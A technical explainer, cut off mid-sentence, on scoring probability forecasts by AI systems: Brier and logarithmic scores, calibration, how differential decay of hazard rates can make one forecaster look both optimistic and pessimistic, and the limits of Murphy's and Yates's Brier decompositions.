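# Bias, calibration and differential decay in scoring AI systems' forecasts

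## What does it mean to score a probability forecast?

A probability forecast gives the chance that an event will happen, as a number from 0 (it certainly won't) to 1 (it certainly will). Scoring the forecast means comparing that number with what happened. Glenn Brier published the best-known score in 1950 for weather forecasts. Researchers now use it to score AI systems' forecasts of elections, wars and prices, and sometimes of their own chances of finishing a task. Evaluators then call a system overconfident, pessimistic or well calibrated. These words refer to different quantities, so two verdicts on the same system can seem to conflict when both are correct. This happens most easily when some events happen within days and others take years.

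### One question

An evaluator can score a probability forecast by giving it a penalty that grows with the distance between the forecast and the outcome. If the forecast for "Will X happen by 1 March?" is 0.7, neither outcome can show that it was wrong, because 0.7 means that both are possible.

The Brier score is the square of that distance, with the outcome coded as 1 if X happens and 0 if it does not. The penalty is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if X happens by 1 March and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. The evaluator takes the mean over many questions, and lower is better. A forecaster who answers 0.5 to everything always gets 0.25.

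The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. Written as a penalty, the score for a forecast of 0.7 is −ln 0.7 = 0.36 if X happens and −ln 0.3 = 1.20 if it does not. (Many evaluators leave out the minus sign, and then higher is better.) The logarithmic and Brier scores differ sharply when a forecast near certainty turns out wrong. If X does not happen, moving the forecast from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the Brier penalty from 0.81 to 0.98 but doubles the logarithmic penalty from 2.3 to 4.6, and a forecast of 1 makes the logarithmic penalty infinite.

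Both are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it believes. A forecaster that believes an event has a 0.7 probability expects a Brier penalty of 0.21 if it reports 0.7, 0.25 if it reports 0.5, and 0.30 if it reports 1.

A simpler measure, the share of questions a forecaster gets right, loses most of this. Li, Li and Cong (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* that forecasts of 0.55 and 0.95 both count as a yes, though they express very different confidence. The share also depends heavily on how hard the questions were. An 85 percent hit rate can't be interpreted without knowing whether the questions were as easy as predicting a sunrise, an example from Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

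Brier scores also depend on the questions, so they need a reference point. Li and colleagues put 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket to six language models. On the later questions, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, well below the 0.25 that comes from always forecasting 50%. But a constant forecast equal to the share of those questions that resolved yes scored about 0.216, so the models' gain over this reference was only 0.024 to 0.033. The reference is slightly unfair to the models, because nobody knows that share in advance. The models also worked from the question text alone, with no news search, so the result doesn't show how well the best AI forecasters do.

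### Many questions

The simplest summary of a forecaster's errors is the mean signed error, the average of forecast minus outcome. If a forecaster says 0.7 on ten questions and six of the events happen, the mean signed error is 0.7 − 0.6 = +0.1. A positive value means the forecasts were too high on average. A lasting tendency to forecast too high or too low on average is called a level bias.

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 0.7, about 70 percent happen, and of those put at 0.2, about 20 percent happen. A reliability diagram plots observed frequency on the vertical axis against stated probability on the horizontal axis, so perfectly calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal. If six of ten events forecast at 0.7 happen, the point is at height 0.6, below the diagonal, because the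 forecasts were too high.

Expected calibration error reduces the diagram to one number. The evaluator groups forecasts of similar probability into bins, finds the absolute gap between the average forecast and the observed frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of forecasts. If the evaluator adds thirty forecasts at 0.2 to those ten forecasts, and six of the thirty come true, the second bin has no gap because 6/30 = 0.2. The expected calibration error is then (10 × 0.1 + 30 × 0) / 40 = 0.025.

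Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. One common measure, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen event that happened had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen event that did not, with ties counting half. It is 1 for perfect discrimination and 0.5 for none. A forecaster can discriminate perfectly and still be badly calibrated, for example by giving 0.02 to every event that happens and 0.01 to every event that does not.

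A made-up set of twenty questions shows how far these measures can diverge. Seven of the ten "likelier" events happen, as do three of the ten "less likely" ones.

| Forecaster | Forecast for likelier ten | Forecast for less likely ten | Mean signed error | Expected calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| Overconfident | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
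| Too high | 0.9 | 0.5 | +0.2 | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Too low | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The overconfident forecaster is badly calibrated even though its mean signed error is zero. Its forecasts are 0.2 too high for the likelier events and 0.2 too low for the others, so the errors cancel. Expected calibration error detects the problem, but because it is unsigned, it is also 0.2 for the forecaster who is too high and the one who is too low. It therefore can't show whether a system's probabilities are too high, let alone whether the system is optimistic or pessimistic.

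Dropping the sign also stops chance errors from cancelling between bins. Even if a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives ten questions a probability of 0.7, the fraction that come true will differ from 0.7 by about 0.11 on average, by luck alone.

The forecaster who always says 0.5 is perfectly calibrated here but useless. Four of the five forecasters have a Brier score of 0.25 for different reasons, which is why statisticians often split that score into parts.

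### Too high for whom?

"Optimistic" describes a forecast's direction relative to what somebody wants, so an evaluator who uses the word has to say what that is. A forecast that puts the probability too high is optimistic if the event is a cure for a disease and pessimistic if it is a war.

This matters when a question set contains both welcome and unwelcome events. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.7 to each of ten cures and 0.3 to each of ten wars, and half of each happen. The forecasts are 0.2 too high for the cures and 0.2 too low for the wars, so the mean signed error is zero even though the forecaster erred toward the happier outcome on both kinds of question. To detect this, the evaluator must flip the sign of the error for unwelcome events, and should fix the list of those events before seeing the results. Many events can't be classified this way. An election result is good news to one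 side only, and few people care whether an exchange rate ends the month above some threshold.

### Deadlines

The question about X also has a date by which it must resolve. The time between making a forecast and that date is the forecast horizon, and a sensible probability usually depends on it.

Two ideas from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with waiting times, make the dependence exact. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. The survival curve gives the probability, as a function of time, that the event has not yet happened. When the hazard rate is constant, the survival curve is exp(−rate × t), and so

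P(event by t) = 1 − exp(−rate × t).

If an event X has a constant hazard rate of 0.1 per month, a forecaster who knows this should say, a year before the deadline, that X has a probability of 1 − exp(−1.2), or 0.70, of happening in time. If X still has not happened nine months later, the forecast should be 1 − exp(−0.3), or 0.26. The forecast fell because less time remained. The forecaster still believes in the same rate, so an evaluator would be wrong to read the fall as growing pessimism.

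Real hazard rates are seldom constant. The hazard rate for a scheduled vote, for example, is almost zero until the day of the vote. Rates also differ widely between kinds of event, so some survival curves drop within a week while others hardly move in a year. "Differential decay", which is not an established term, describes a set of outcomes whose survival curves fall at different speeds.

### AI systems against human forecasters

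An AI forecaster is usually a general-purpose language model inside a program that has it do research before it gives a probability. The standard comparison is with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments.

ForecastBench is one of the main benchmarks for scoring AI systems' forecasts. Its questions cover only events whose outcomes nobody yet knows, so, as Epoch AI notes, a model can't have seen the answers in training. Some questions come from prediction markets, and a program generates the others from databases of prices, conflicts and economic statistics. When Karger, Bastani and colleagues introduced the benchmark in *ForecastBench* (2025), experts beat the best language model.

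That lead has probably gone, according to *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026), by the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark. The institute found no statistically significant difference between the superforecasters and the top system, from Cassi AI (one-sided p = 0.41). Entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were also within the margin of error. On market questions, Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast.

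The human side of the comparison is its weak point. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and relies on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty to cover the time since, an extrapolation that it says grows less reliable with time. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) counted 39 superforecasters, who answered once, in July 2024, and 57 resolved market questions from that round. The benchmark also gives forecasters on the tournament leaderboard a market price. Of 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than that price, and none clearly beat it after a correction for the number of tests. Parity with superforecasters may therefore be due in good part to a shared starting point. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services and so has a stake in the answer, raised related objections in *Not So Fast* in July.

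Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a more direct contest in which its professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions in the same season. In May 2026 the professionals were still ahead, which seemed to contradict the institute's finding two months later. Newer results have removed most of the conflict. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported on 1 December that the bot team trailed by 20.03 points a question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in summer 2026.

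These points are a form of the logarithmic score, calculated as 100 times the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two teams gave to what happened. The bots would trail by 20 points if they gave a probability of 0.57 to outcomes that the professionals correctly predicted with a probability of 0.70. A deficit of 0.26 corresponds to 0.698 against 0.70. The professionals' lead was clear a year earlier, but the summer gap is statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.935), although a gap that small in a noisy sample does not prove that the teams were equal. Individual professionals still took the top four places, and six of the top ten, in a ranking of single forecasters.

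Other recent evidence supports this. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament, in August 2026. De Neufville works with one of the competing companies. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) goes further, saying that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions. It makes an exception for conditional questions ("if A happens, how likely is B?"), where experts Alexander spoke to thought AI still trailed top superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 that would replace the 2024 baseline, but no results had appeared by early December.

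AI systems also make forecasts about themselves, called self-predictions. Before starting a programming task, an agent (a model that carries out multi-step work with software tools) can state its chance of success, the likely cost, or how it will behave. The same scores apply to these forecasts. An agent that puts its chance of passing the tests at 0.7 and then fails them receives a Brier penalty of 0.49, just as it would for a wrong forecast about X.

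## How can one forecaster look optimistic and pessimistic at once?

*OptimismBench* (2026), a test of bias in language models' probability judgments, labels 14 of 16 models optimistic and two pessimistic, which gives each model's bias a single sign. But on questions with deadlines, the sign of a forecaster's average error can depend on the deadline, even if its beliefs stay the same. A small constructed example shows how.

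### Two speeds, one guess

Take a large set of events that everyone wants to happen, such as research milestones. Half of them are fast, with a constant hazard rate of 0.5 a month. The other half are slow, with a rate of 0.05. The forecaster does not separate them and uses a rate of 0.15 for every event, so its probability that an event happens within t months is 1 − exp(−0.15t). The share that really happens is

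share by t = 1 − ½ exp(−0.5t) − ½ exp(−0.05t).

Because the events are welcome, a forecast that is too high is optimistic and one that is too low is pessimistic.

| Deadline | Forecast for every event | Share of fast events that happen | Share of slow events that happen | Share of all events that happen | Mean signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.22 | −0.08 |
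| 3 months | 0.36 | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.46 | −0.10 |
| 6 months | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.26 | 0.60 | −0.01 |
| 12 months | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.72 | +0.11 |
| 24 months | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.85 | +0.12 |

This forecaster will look pessimistic to an evaluator who sets one-month deadlines, almost perfect to one who sets six-month deadlines, and optimistic to one who sets twelve-month deadlines, even though all three have done their calculations correctly.

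The contradiction disappears when the evaluator looks at fast and slow events separately. At every deadline, the forecaster's probabilities are too low for fast events and too high for slow ones, but the relative size of the two errors changes. At one month, the probabilities are 0.25 too low for fast events and only 0.09 too high for slow ones, so the average error is negative. By twelve months, nearly all the fast events have happened and the probabilities for them are almost high enough, but those for slow events are 0.38 too high.

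This difference in speed is the differential decay described earlier. (Persuasion researchers use the term for an unrelated memory effect.) Differential decay does no harm if the forecaster can distinguish fast events from slow ones. It causes errors when the forecaster's rates are closer together than the real ones, even if they aren't identical. For example, a forecaster that uses 0.3 for the fast events and 0.08 for the slow ones captures most of the difference, but its forecasts are still 0.05 too low on average at one month and 0.07 too high at twelve.

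Using a single rate of 0.15 is also an easy mistake to make. Suppose the forecaster had followed 1,000 earlier events with the same mix for eight and a half months. About 666 would have happened, and the waiting time across all 1,000 would total roughly 4,450 months. Dividing 666 by 4,450 gives a rate of 0.15 per month. This is the standard way to estimate a constant hazard rate, and it is wrong here only because the events have different rates.

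People who build AI forecasters encourage similar calculations. In *Forecast-Dojo*, a set of replayable forecasting tasks for language models, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) prompt the models with the formula 1 − exp(−kt/n) for the probability that a type of event will occur in the t years remaining, if it occurred k times in n years. They tell the models to treat the result as one piece of evidence, only as good as its assumptions. *Decay Functions* describes a forecasting bot whose builder has a language model sort questions into constant, rising and falling hazards, with constant as the default for most. The builder considers this default the conservative choice because it claims no knowledge of timing. It is conservative about the shape of one event's curve, but it doesn't prevent the bot from giving the same rate to events whose true rates differ.

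### Why the curves must cross

The set as a whole slows down over time, although no event in it does. At the start, half of the open events are fast, so the overall hazard rate is the average of 0.5 and 0.05, or 0.275 a month. The fast events soon happen and leave the set, and the events still waiting are increasingly the slow ones. If π(t) is the fast share of the events that have not happened by month t, then

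overall hazard at t = π(t) × 0.5 + (1 − π(t)) × 0.05, with π(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(0.45t)).

The fast share drops from 0.50 to 0.21 after three months and 0.06 after six. The overall hazard drops with it, from 0.275 to 0.14 and then 0.08, and keeps falling towards 0.05.

This effect is well known in the study of populations. *Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) uses it to reinterpret the finding that released prisoners become less likely to reoffend as time passes. The decline could come from individuals gradually reforming, but it would also appear if there were two groups, each with a constant risk, because those at high risk return to prison first. In the paper's illustration, 80 percent of the former prisoners have a hazard of 0.06 and the rest 0.01. The overall hazard falls from 0.05 to about 0.014 by time 75, although no individual's hazard changes.

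The crossing happens because the overall hazard falls over time. The share of events that have happened by month t depends on the average overall hazard from the start to month t. In the example, this average starts at 0.275 and falls steadily towards 0.05, so it passes the forecaster's assumed 0.15 exactly once, at about 6.4 months. Before then, events have happened faster on average since the start than the forecaster assumed, and afterwards they have happened more slowly.

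The same argument applies to any single rate between 0.05 and 0.275, but the timing of the crossing depends heavily on the rate. It comes at 1.0 month for a forecaster that uses 0.25, at 3.2 months for 0.20 and at 13.8 months for 0.10. An evaluator who tested the 0.10 forecaster only with deadlines of up to a year would find it pessimistic every time and might reasonably but wrongly conclude that it was always pessimistic. The timing also depends on the share of fast events.

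The date of the forecast matters as well as the deadline. Suppose the evaluator comes back after six months and asks about the events that are still open, with a new deadline three months away. The forecaster says 36 percent, as it did for three-month deadlines at the start. Back then, 46 percent of the events happened in time, but now only 18 percent of the open events do, because 94 percent of them are slow. The same probability at the same forecast horizon was pessimistic in the first round and is optimistic in the second. Once the overall hazard has fallen below 0.15 per month, after about 2.8 months, the forecaster is optimistic about the remaining events at every horizon. To avoid this, it would have to treat each month that an event stays open as evidence that the event is slow, and lower its rate.

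### The median and the mean disagree

The problem remains even when a question has no deadline and asks when an event will happen. The evaluator can compare the forecaster's typical waiting time with the real one, but there is more than one way to define a typical waiting time.

With a rate of 0.15 per month, the forecaster looks pessimistic about welcome events when judged by its median waiting time and optimistic when judged by its mean. Its median is ln 2 / 0.15, or 4.6 months, but half of the events happen within 3.6 months, so it expects them too late. Its mean is 1 / 0.15, or 6.7 months. Fast events take 2 months on average and slow events take 20, so the true mean is 11 months and the forecaster expects the events too soon.

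The median and mean depend on different parts of the survival curve. The median is the time when the curve reaches one half, which is 3.6 months. This is before the crossing, when most events so far have been fast ones. The mean is the whole area under the curve, including the long tail of slow events, which contribute 10 of the 11 months. Before the crossing, the forecaster's curve lies above the true one, which adds 0.4 months to the forecaster's mean. After the crossing, it lies below the true one, which subtracts 4.7 months and leaves the forecaster's mean 4.3 months too short.

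A forecaster looks optimistic on one of the median and mean and pessimistic on the other only if its rate is between about 0.09 and 0.19. This range is narrower than the one that produces the contradiction between deadlines. For example, a forecaster that used 0.25 would have a median and a mean that were both too short, so it would look optimistic on both, but it would still look slightly pessimistic at deadlines shorter than one month.

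### Three faults and the patterns they leave

A forecaster that is too low at one deadline and too high at another may be using one rate for everything. It might instead have a level bias, or its probabilities might be too extreme, meaning too close to 0 and 1. The next table gives the mean signed errors for all three faults on the same set of events.

| Forecaster | Events | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
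|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rate for all | Fast | −0.25 | −0.41 | −0.36 | −0.16 | −0.03 |
| | Slow | +0.09 | +0.22 | +0.33 | +0.38 | +0.27 |
| | All | −0.08 | −0.10 | −0.01 | +0.11 | +0.12 |
| Every rate doubled | Fast | +0.24 | +0.17 | +0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | Slow | +0.05 | +0.12 | +0.19 | +0.25 | +0.21 |
| | All | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.12 | +0.13 | +0.11 |
| Too extreme | Fast | −0.10 | +0.15 | +0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
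| | Slow | −0.05 | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.05 | +0.14 |
| | All | −0.07 | +0.02 | −0.05 | −0.02 | +0.07 |

**Level bias.** The forecaster in the middle rows correctly identifies which events are fast but doubles every hazard rate, to 1.0 and 0.1. Its forecast for three months equals the true probability for six, so it is too high for both kinds of event at every deadline. (The errors shown as zero are tiny positive ones, because almost all the fast events have happened by those deadlines.) Its median and mean waiting times are both half the true ones, so both show that it expects events too early. The size of the error varies with the deadline and shrinks toward zero over very long periods, when almost every event has happened, so an evaluator should check whether the error has the same sign at every deadline.

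Incentives can produce this type of error. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, point out that a question about whether an event will happen by some date resolves as soon as the event happens, but otherwise stays open until the deadline. A forecaster who prefers earlier rewards therefore has a reason to care more about the cases in which the event comes early, and so to exaggerate their probability. They prove that such a forecaster's most rewarding forecast is at or above the honest one at every date. When the hazard rate is constant and the window very long, their formula reduces to adding the forecaster's discount rate to the hazard rate. With a discount rate of 0.01 a month, a slow event's hazard rate of 0.05 becomes 0.06 and a fast event's rate of 0.5 becomes 0.51. They also found strong evidence in Metaculus data that human forecasters respond to this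 incentive. The direction of the error is less clear for events that can be ruled out before the deadline, such as a candidate's appointment to a job that might go to somebody else first.

The forecaster in the bottom rows gives **probabilities that are too extreme**. It starts from the true probability for each kind of event and doubles its log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p). This turns 0.6 into 0.69 and 0.9 into 0.99, and moves probabilities below one half closer to zero. The forecaster's errors change sign when the true probability passes one half, which happens after 1.4 months for fast events and 13.9 months for slow ones. The average error over all events goes from negative to positive, back to negative and then to positive again. Someone who saw only the results for one and twenty-four months could easily mistake this forecaster for the one that uses a single rate.

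Training can make an AI forecaster too extreme without making it much worse at picking the most likely outcome. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model by having it forecast each question several times and reinforcing the attempts that scored better than the group's average. The usual version of this method also divides the rewards by their spread within the group. That spread depends partly on which outcome occurred, so the division gives some outcomes more weight than their probabilities justify. When they trained on a logarithmic score, the Brier score was worse with the division (0.779) than without it (0.687), on the scale from 0 to 2 used for questions with many options. The division made the model more confident and worse calibrated, but the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant (p = 0.114). Their mathematics shows that the same distortion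 can flatten probabilities in other circumstances, so it does not always cause the overconfidence seen in this experiment.

If a forecaster applies one decay rate to all events, the sign of the error stays the same within each kind of event but differs between kinds. This distinguishes the fault from level bias, which gives both kinds the same sign, and from extreme probabilities, which change the sign within a kind. To use this test, an evaluator must assign questions to decay classes before they resolve. Sorting them afterwards by how quickly the events happened would guarantee that the "fast" ones looked underpredicted.

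A reliability diagram is a poor substitute for this test. If the evaluator puts all the deadlines on one diagram, the forecaster with a single rate looks overconfident. Its points at 0.14 and 0.36 lie above the diagonal because those forecasts are too low, and its points at 0.83 and 0.97 lie below it because those are too high. Moving every forecast towards the middle, the obvious remedy for overconfidence, would improve the averages here but would not correct the real fault, which is that the forecaster gives a fast event and a slow event the same probability.

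Discrimination helps tell the three faults apart if the evaluator measures it at one deadline at a time. At one month, the forecaster that doubles the rates and the one that exaggerates the probabilities both score 0.75 for discrimination, because they still rank every fast event above every slow one. The forecaster with a single rate scores 0.50, no better than chance. This check doesn't need decay classes, but a low score could also mean that the forecaster lacked information. If the evaluator has decay classes, a regression of outcomes on forecasts can separate the three faults more formally.

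### When the sign does not flip

Differential decay often doesn't flip the sign of a forecaster's average error. A forecaster that uses the right rate for each event has no average error at any deadline. A forecaster that can't discriminate between fast and slow events, but knows the mix, also has no average error if it forecasts the true overall share, 0.22 at one month and 0.72 at twelve. This second forecaster is also perfectly calibrated at every deadline.

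The flip also disappears if the guessed rate is far enough off. With a single rate of 0.275 or more, the forecaster in the example is too high on average at every deadline, and with a rate of 0.05 or less it is too low at every deadline. The average error over the whole set then keeps the same sign, as it would with a level bias, so the two faults can be distinguished only by scoring fast and slow events separately. If the rate is above 0.5 or below 0.05, the errors for fast and slow events also share a sign, so even their separate signs don't distinguish the faults.

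A flip also doesn't prove that a set contains events of different speeds, because the hazard of a single event can change over time. *Decay Functions* gives the example of a ceasefire, which is most likely to collapse in its first days or weeks. A forecaster that assumes a constant hazard can then be too low early and too high late on ceasefires alone. If the hazard rises, the order reverses. In the same post's example of a debt-ceiling negotiation, only a tenth of the total chance of a deal falls in the first eleven months of the year, and more than half falls on the last day. If the chance of a deal within the year is 0.7, the chance by the end of November is 0.07, but a forecaster that spread the 0.7 over the year at a constant hazard would say 0.67.

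An evaluator can see this pattern only if the deadlines cover a wide enough range. Half of the forecasts in the *AlphaBet* test set had six days or less to run, so they provide little evidence about errors at a year. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a much wider range in ForecastBench, whose database questions require forecasts at eight horizons between 7 and 3,650 days. These questions are useful for comparing errors across horizons, but they are about whether a value will be higher or lower on a certain date than it is now. No event has to happen before a deadline, so there is no survival curve, and the probability need not rise with the horizon.

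Records of human forecasts show how hard it is to identify a fault from horizons alone. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* examined 47,548 predictions on the website PredictionBook and 798 resolved questions on Metaculus. On both sites forecasters overestimated the chance that a question would resolve yes, and the overestimate seemed to grow with the time to resolution. That could be a level bias, but it could equally be what a single rate produces once the deadlines are past the crossing. The author suspected that forecasters neglected base rates, and warned that the questions with long horizons may differ in kind from the short ones. The way of measuring time may also have contributed. A question about whether something will happen by a deadline can resolve early only if the thing happens. If the evaluator counts time up to the actual resolution instead of the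 deadline, the early yeses all go into the short group, and forecasts in the long group will look too high even if the forecasters made no mistake.

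## What do the standard decompositions of the Brier score show, and what do they hide?

Two forecasters can have equal Brier scores for different reasons, so statisticians split the score into parts that add up to it. The most common split, which the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973, works well when all the questions have the same forecast horizon, but it can overstate a forecaster's skill when the horizons differ.

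### Murphy's three terms

The derivation starts by grouping the questions that received the same forecast. Suppose that every question in a group has the forecast f, and that a share s of the group's events happen. The error on a question with outcome x is f − x, which equals (f − s) + (s − x). Square this and average it over the group. The cross term disappears, because s is the group's average outcome and the differences s − x sum to zero. This leaves

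average squared error in the group = (f − s)² + s(1 − s).

The last term is the variance of a set of zeros and ones whose average is s.

Murphy's split breaks up that last term. If b is the share of all events that happen, the outcomes have a total variance of b(1 − b). This total is the average variance within the groups plus the variance between them, so the part within the groups is b(1 − b) minus the average of (s − b)². Averaging over all the questions then gives

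Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty, where

- reliability = average of (f − s)²
- resolution = average of (s − b)²
- uncertainty = b(1 − b).

Despite its name, reliability measures calibration error, so lower is better. Resolution is higher when the forecaster's groups differ more in how often their events happen. Uncertainty depends only on the questions.

Siegert (2017), in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, shows that each term is a Brier score or a difference between two Brier scores. Uncertainty is the score of a constant forecast of b. Reliability is how much the forecaster's score falls when each forecast is replaced with its group's observed share, which recalibrates the forecasts perfectly in hindsight. Resolution is how much lower the recalibrated forecasts score than the constant forecast.

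In the twenty-question example from the start, the calibrated forecaster's score of 0.21 is 0 − 0.04 + 0.25. The forecaster who always says 0.5 gets 0 − 0 + 0.25. The overconfident forecaster, the one who forecasts too high and the one who forecasts too low all get 0.04 − 0.04 + 0.25. Murphy's terms separate the uninformative forecaster from the informative ones, but they are the same for the three miscalibrated ones because squaring removes the direction of the error.

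Because the resolution term is squared, it also doesn't show whether forecasts point in the right direction. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, a 2026 paper on evaluating classifiers, points out the extreme case: a forecaster that says 0 whenever the event happens and 1 whenever it doesn't has the highest possible resolution. Its failure appears only in the reliability term, which is 1.

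The uncertainty term matters whenever two forecasters answer different questions. *External Correspondence* (Yates, 1982) gives a hypothetical example of two doctors who estimate the probability that their patients have a disease. The first has a Brier score of 0.13 and the second 0.23, so the first looks better, but 10 percent of the first doctor's patients have the disease, against 45 percent of the second's. Subtracting the uncertainty term from each score leaves +0.04 for the first doctor and −0.0175 for the second. The first therefore did worse than a constant forecast of 10 percent, while the second did better than a constant forecast of 45 percent.

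### The two-speed example, apart and pooled

At any single deadline, the forecaster in the two-speed example gives every event the same probability, so there is only one group. Resolution is then zero, and reliability is simply the square of the mean signed error. The table adds a pooled column for an evaluator who puts equal numbers of one-month and twelve-month questions into one set. (Some columns are off by one in the last digit because of rounding.)

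| | 1 month | 12 months | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean signed error | −0.082 | +0.110 | +0.014 |
| Reliability | 0.0067 | 0.0122 | 0.0094 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0 | 0.0633 |
| Uncertainty | 0.1722 | 0.1997 | 0.2493 |
| Brier score | 0.1789 | 0.2118 | 0.1954 |

Pooling the one-month and twelve-month questions raises resolution from zero to 0.063, although the forecaster still can't tell one event from another. It gives every event a probability of 0.14 at one month and 0.83 at twelve, so the pooled set has two groups. In the first group 22 percent of the events happen, and in the second 72 percent do. Murphy's formula counts the gap between these rates as resolution, but the gap comes from the evaluator's choice of deadlines. Replacing the twelve-month questions with twenty-four-month ones would raise resolution to 0.099 without any change in the forecaster.

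The area under the ROC curve has the same weakness. It is 0.50 at each deadline and 0.75 in the pooled set.

The forecaster deserves some credit for beating a constant forecast of 0.47, which would have scored 0.249 on the pooled questions. But it has shown only that it knows more events happen in twelve months than in one, which hardly counts as forecasting skill.

The remedy follows from Siegert's version of the split. Siegert warns that the overall share b is often a poor reference forecast, because it ignores patterns that anybody could exploit, and that a poor reference overstates what a forecaster adds. The warning comes with an example from weather forecasting. For forecasts of average European summer temperatures from 1983 to 2009, resolution was 0.079 against the historical average but only 0.043 against a reference that used the previous summer's temperature. (These figures are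 in degrees and use a relative of the Brier score designed for quantities.)

In the two-speed example, the better reference is the share of events that happen by each deadline, 0.22 for the one-month questions and 0.72 for the twelve-month ones. This reference scores 0.186 on the pooled set. The recalibrated forecaster gets the same score, so resolution returns to zero, but reliability is still 0.0094.

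### The information that is missing

Even at a single deadline, Murphy's terms don't show how much a forecaster could have gained by distinguishing fast events from slow ones. In *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026) capture this with a grouping term, which is the average squared gap between the recalibrated forecast and the true probability given everything that could be known about the question. The Brier score is then the sum of reliability, the grouping term, and a remainder that nobody with that information could remove.

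If the evaluator knows which events are fast, the grouping term in the example is 0.030 at one month and 0.075 at twelve. In the pooled set it is the average of the two, 0.052, so mixing deadlines doesn't inflate it. It is also more than five times the reliability term, so most of the forecaster's avoidable loss comes from failing to distinguish fast events from the others. A calibration check can't detect this failure, and recalibration can't repair it.

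The difficulty is that the grouping term requires the true probabilities. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado suggest using a strong reference model in their place. An evaluator who has assigned decay classes in advance can at least measure the part of the loss that those classes explain. (The next section takes up a model that separates bias, noise and lack of information.)

### Yates's split and the missing bias

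Murphy's reliability term mixes two faults, a forecaster that is too high everywhere and one that is too high in some groups and too low in others. Yates's covariance decomposition gives the first its own term. It uses the fact that the average of any squared quantity is its variance plus the square of its average. Applied to the error, forecast minus outcome, this gives

Brier score = variance of outcomes + variance of forecasts − 2 × covariance + (average forecast − average outcome)².

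The last term is the squared mean signed error. The covariance is positive when events that happen tend to get higher forecasts than events that don't, and negative when they tend to get lower ones. It can therefore identify a forecaster who is always wrong, which resolution cannot. The formula also doesn't require grouping the forecasts.

It separates two of the faults in the twenty-question example. The squared bias is 0 for the overconfident forecaster and 0.04 for the other two. The evaluator still needs the mean signed error, before squaring, to tell which of those two forecasts too high.

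For the two-speed forecaster, the terms are as follows.

| | 1 month | 12 months | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of outcomes | 0.1722 | 0.1997 | 0.2493 |
| Variance of forecasts | 0 | 0 | 0.1209 |
| 2 × covariance | 0 | 0 | 0.1750 |
| Squared bias | 0.0067 | 0.0122 | 0.0002 |

At each deadline, Yates's split correctly attributes all the calibration error to bias. In the pooled set, the errors of −8 and +11 percentage points nearly cancel, leaving a bias of +1.4 points. The square of that bias accounts for only 0.0002 of the pooled reliability of 0.0094. The other 0.0092 comes from the difference between the errors at the two deadlines. If 43 percent of the questions had twelve-month deadlines instead of half, the bias would be zero.

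Pooling makes both decompositions misleading. Murphy's reliability term still shows miscalibration but not its direction. Yates's bias term has a direction before squaring, but here it suggests almost no bias. The positive covariance, like the pooled resolution, mostly reflects the deadlines.

*An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (Hebling Vieira, 2026) rewrites the formula so that no term is negative. The terms are the squared difference between the standard deviations of forecasts and outcomes, a penalty for imperfect correlation, and the squared bias. All three are zero only with perfect foresight, which is the wrong standard for most forecasters. The calibrated forecaster in the twenty-question example has a standard deviation of 0.2, against 0.5 for the outcomes, so the first term, the "variance mismatch", is 0.09. Spreading out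 its forecasts to remove the mismatch would make it overconfident and worsen its score.

### Bins

Murphy's formula is exact only if the forecasts in each group are identical. AI systems produce probabilities such as 0.62 and 0.637, so if only identical forecasts were grouped, almost every group would contain just one question. Evaluators therefore sort forecasts into bins and use each bin's average forecast. The three terms then no longer add up to the Brier score.

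Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe (2008), in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, worked out what is missing. Within a bin, the average squared error is the square of the average error plus the variance of the errors. That variance includes the variation of the forecasts inside the bin, and is smaller if the higher forecasts in the bin go with events that happen. The full formula is

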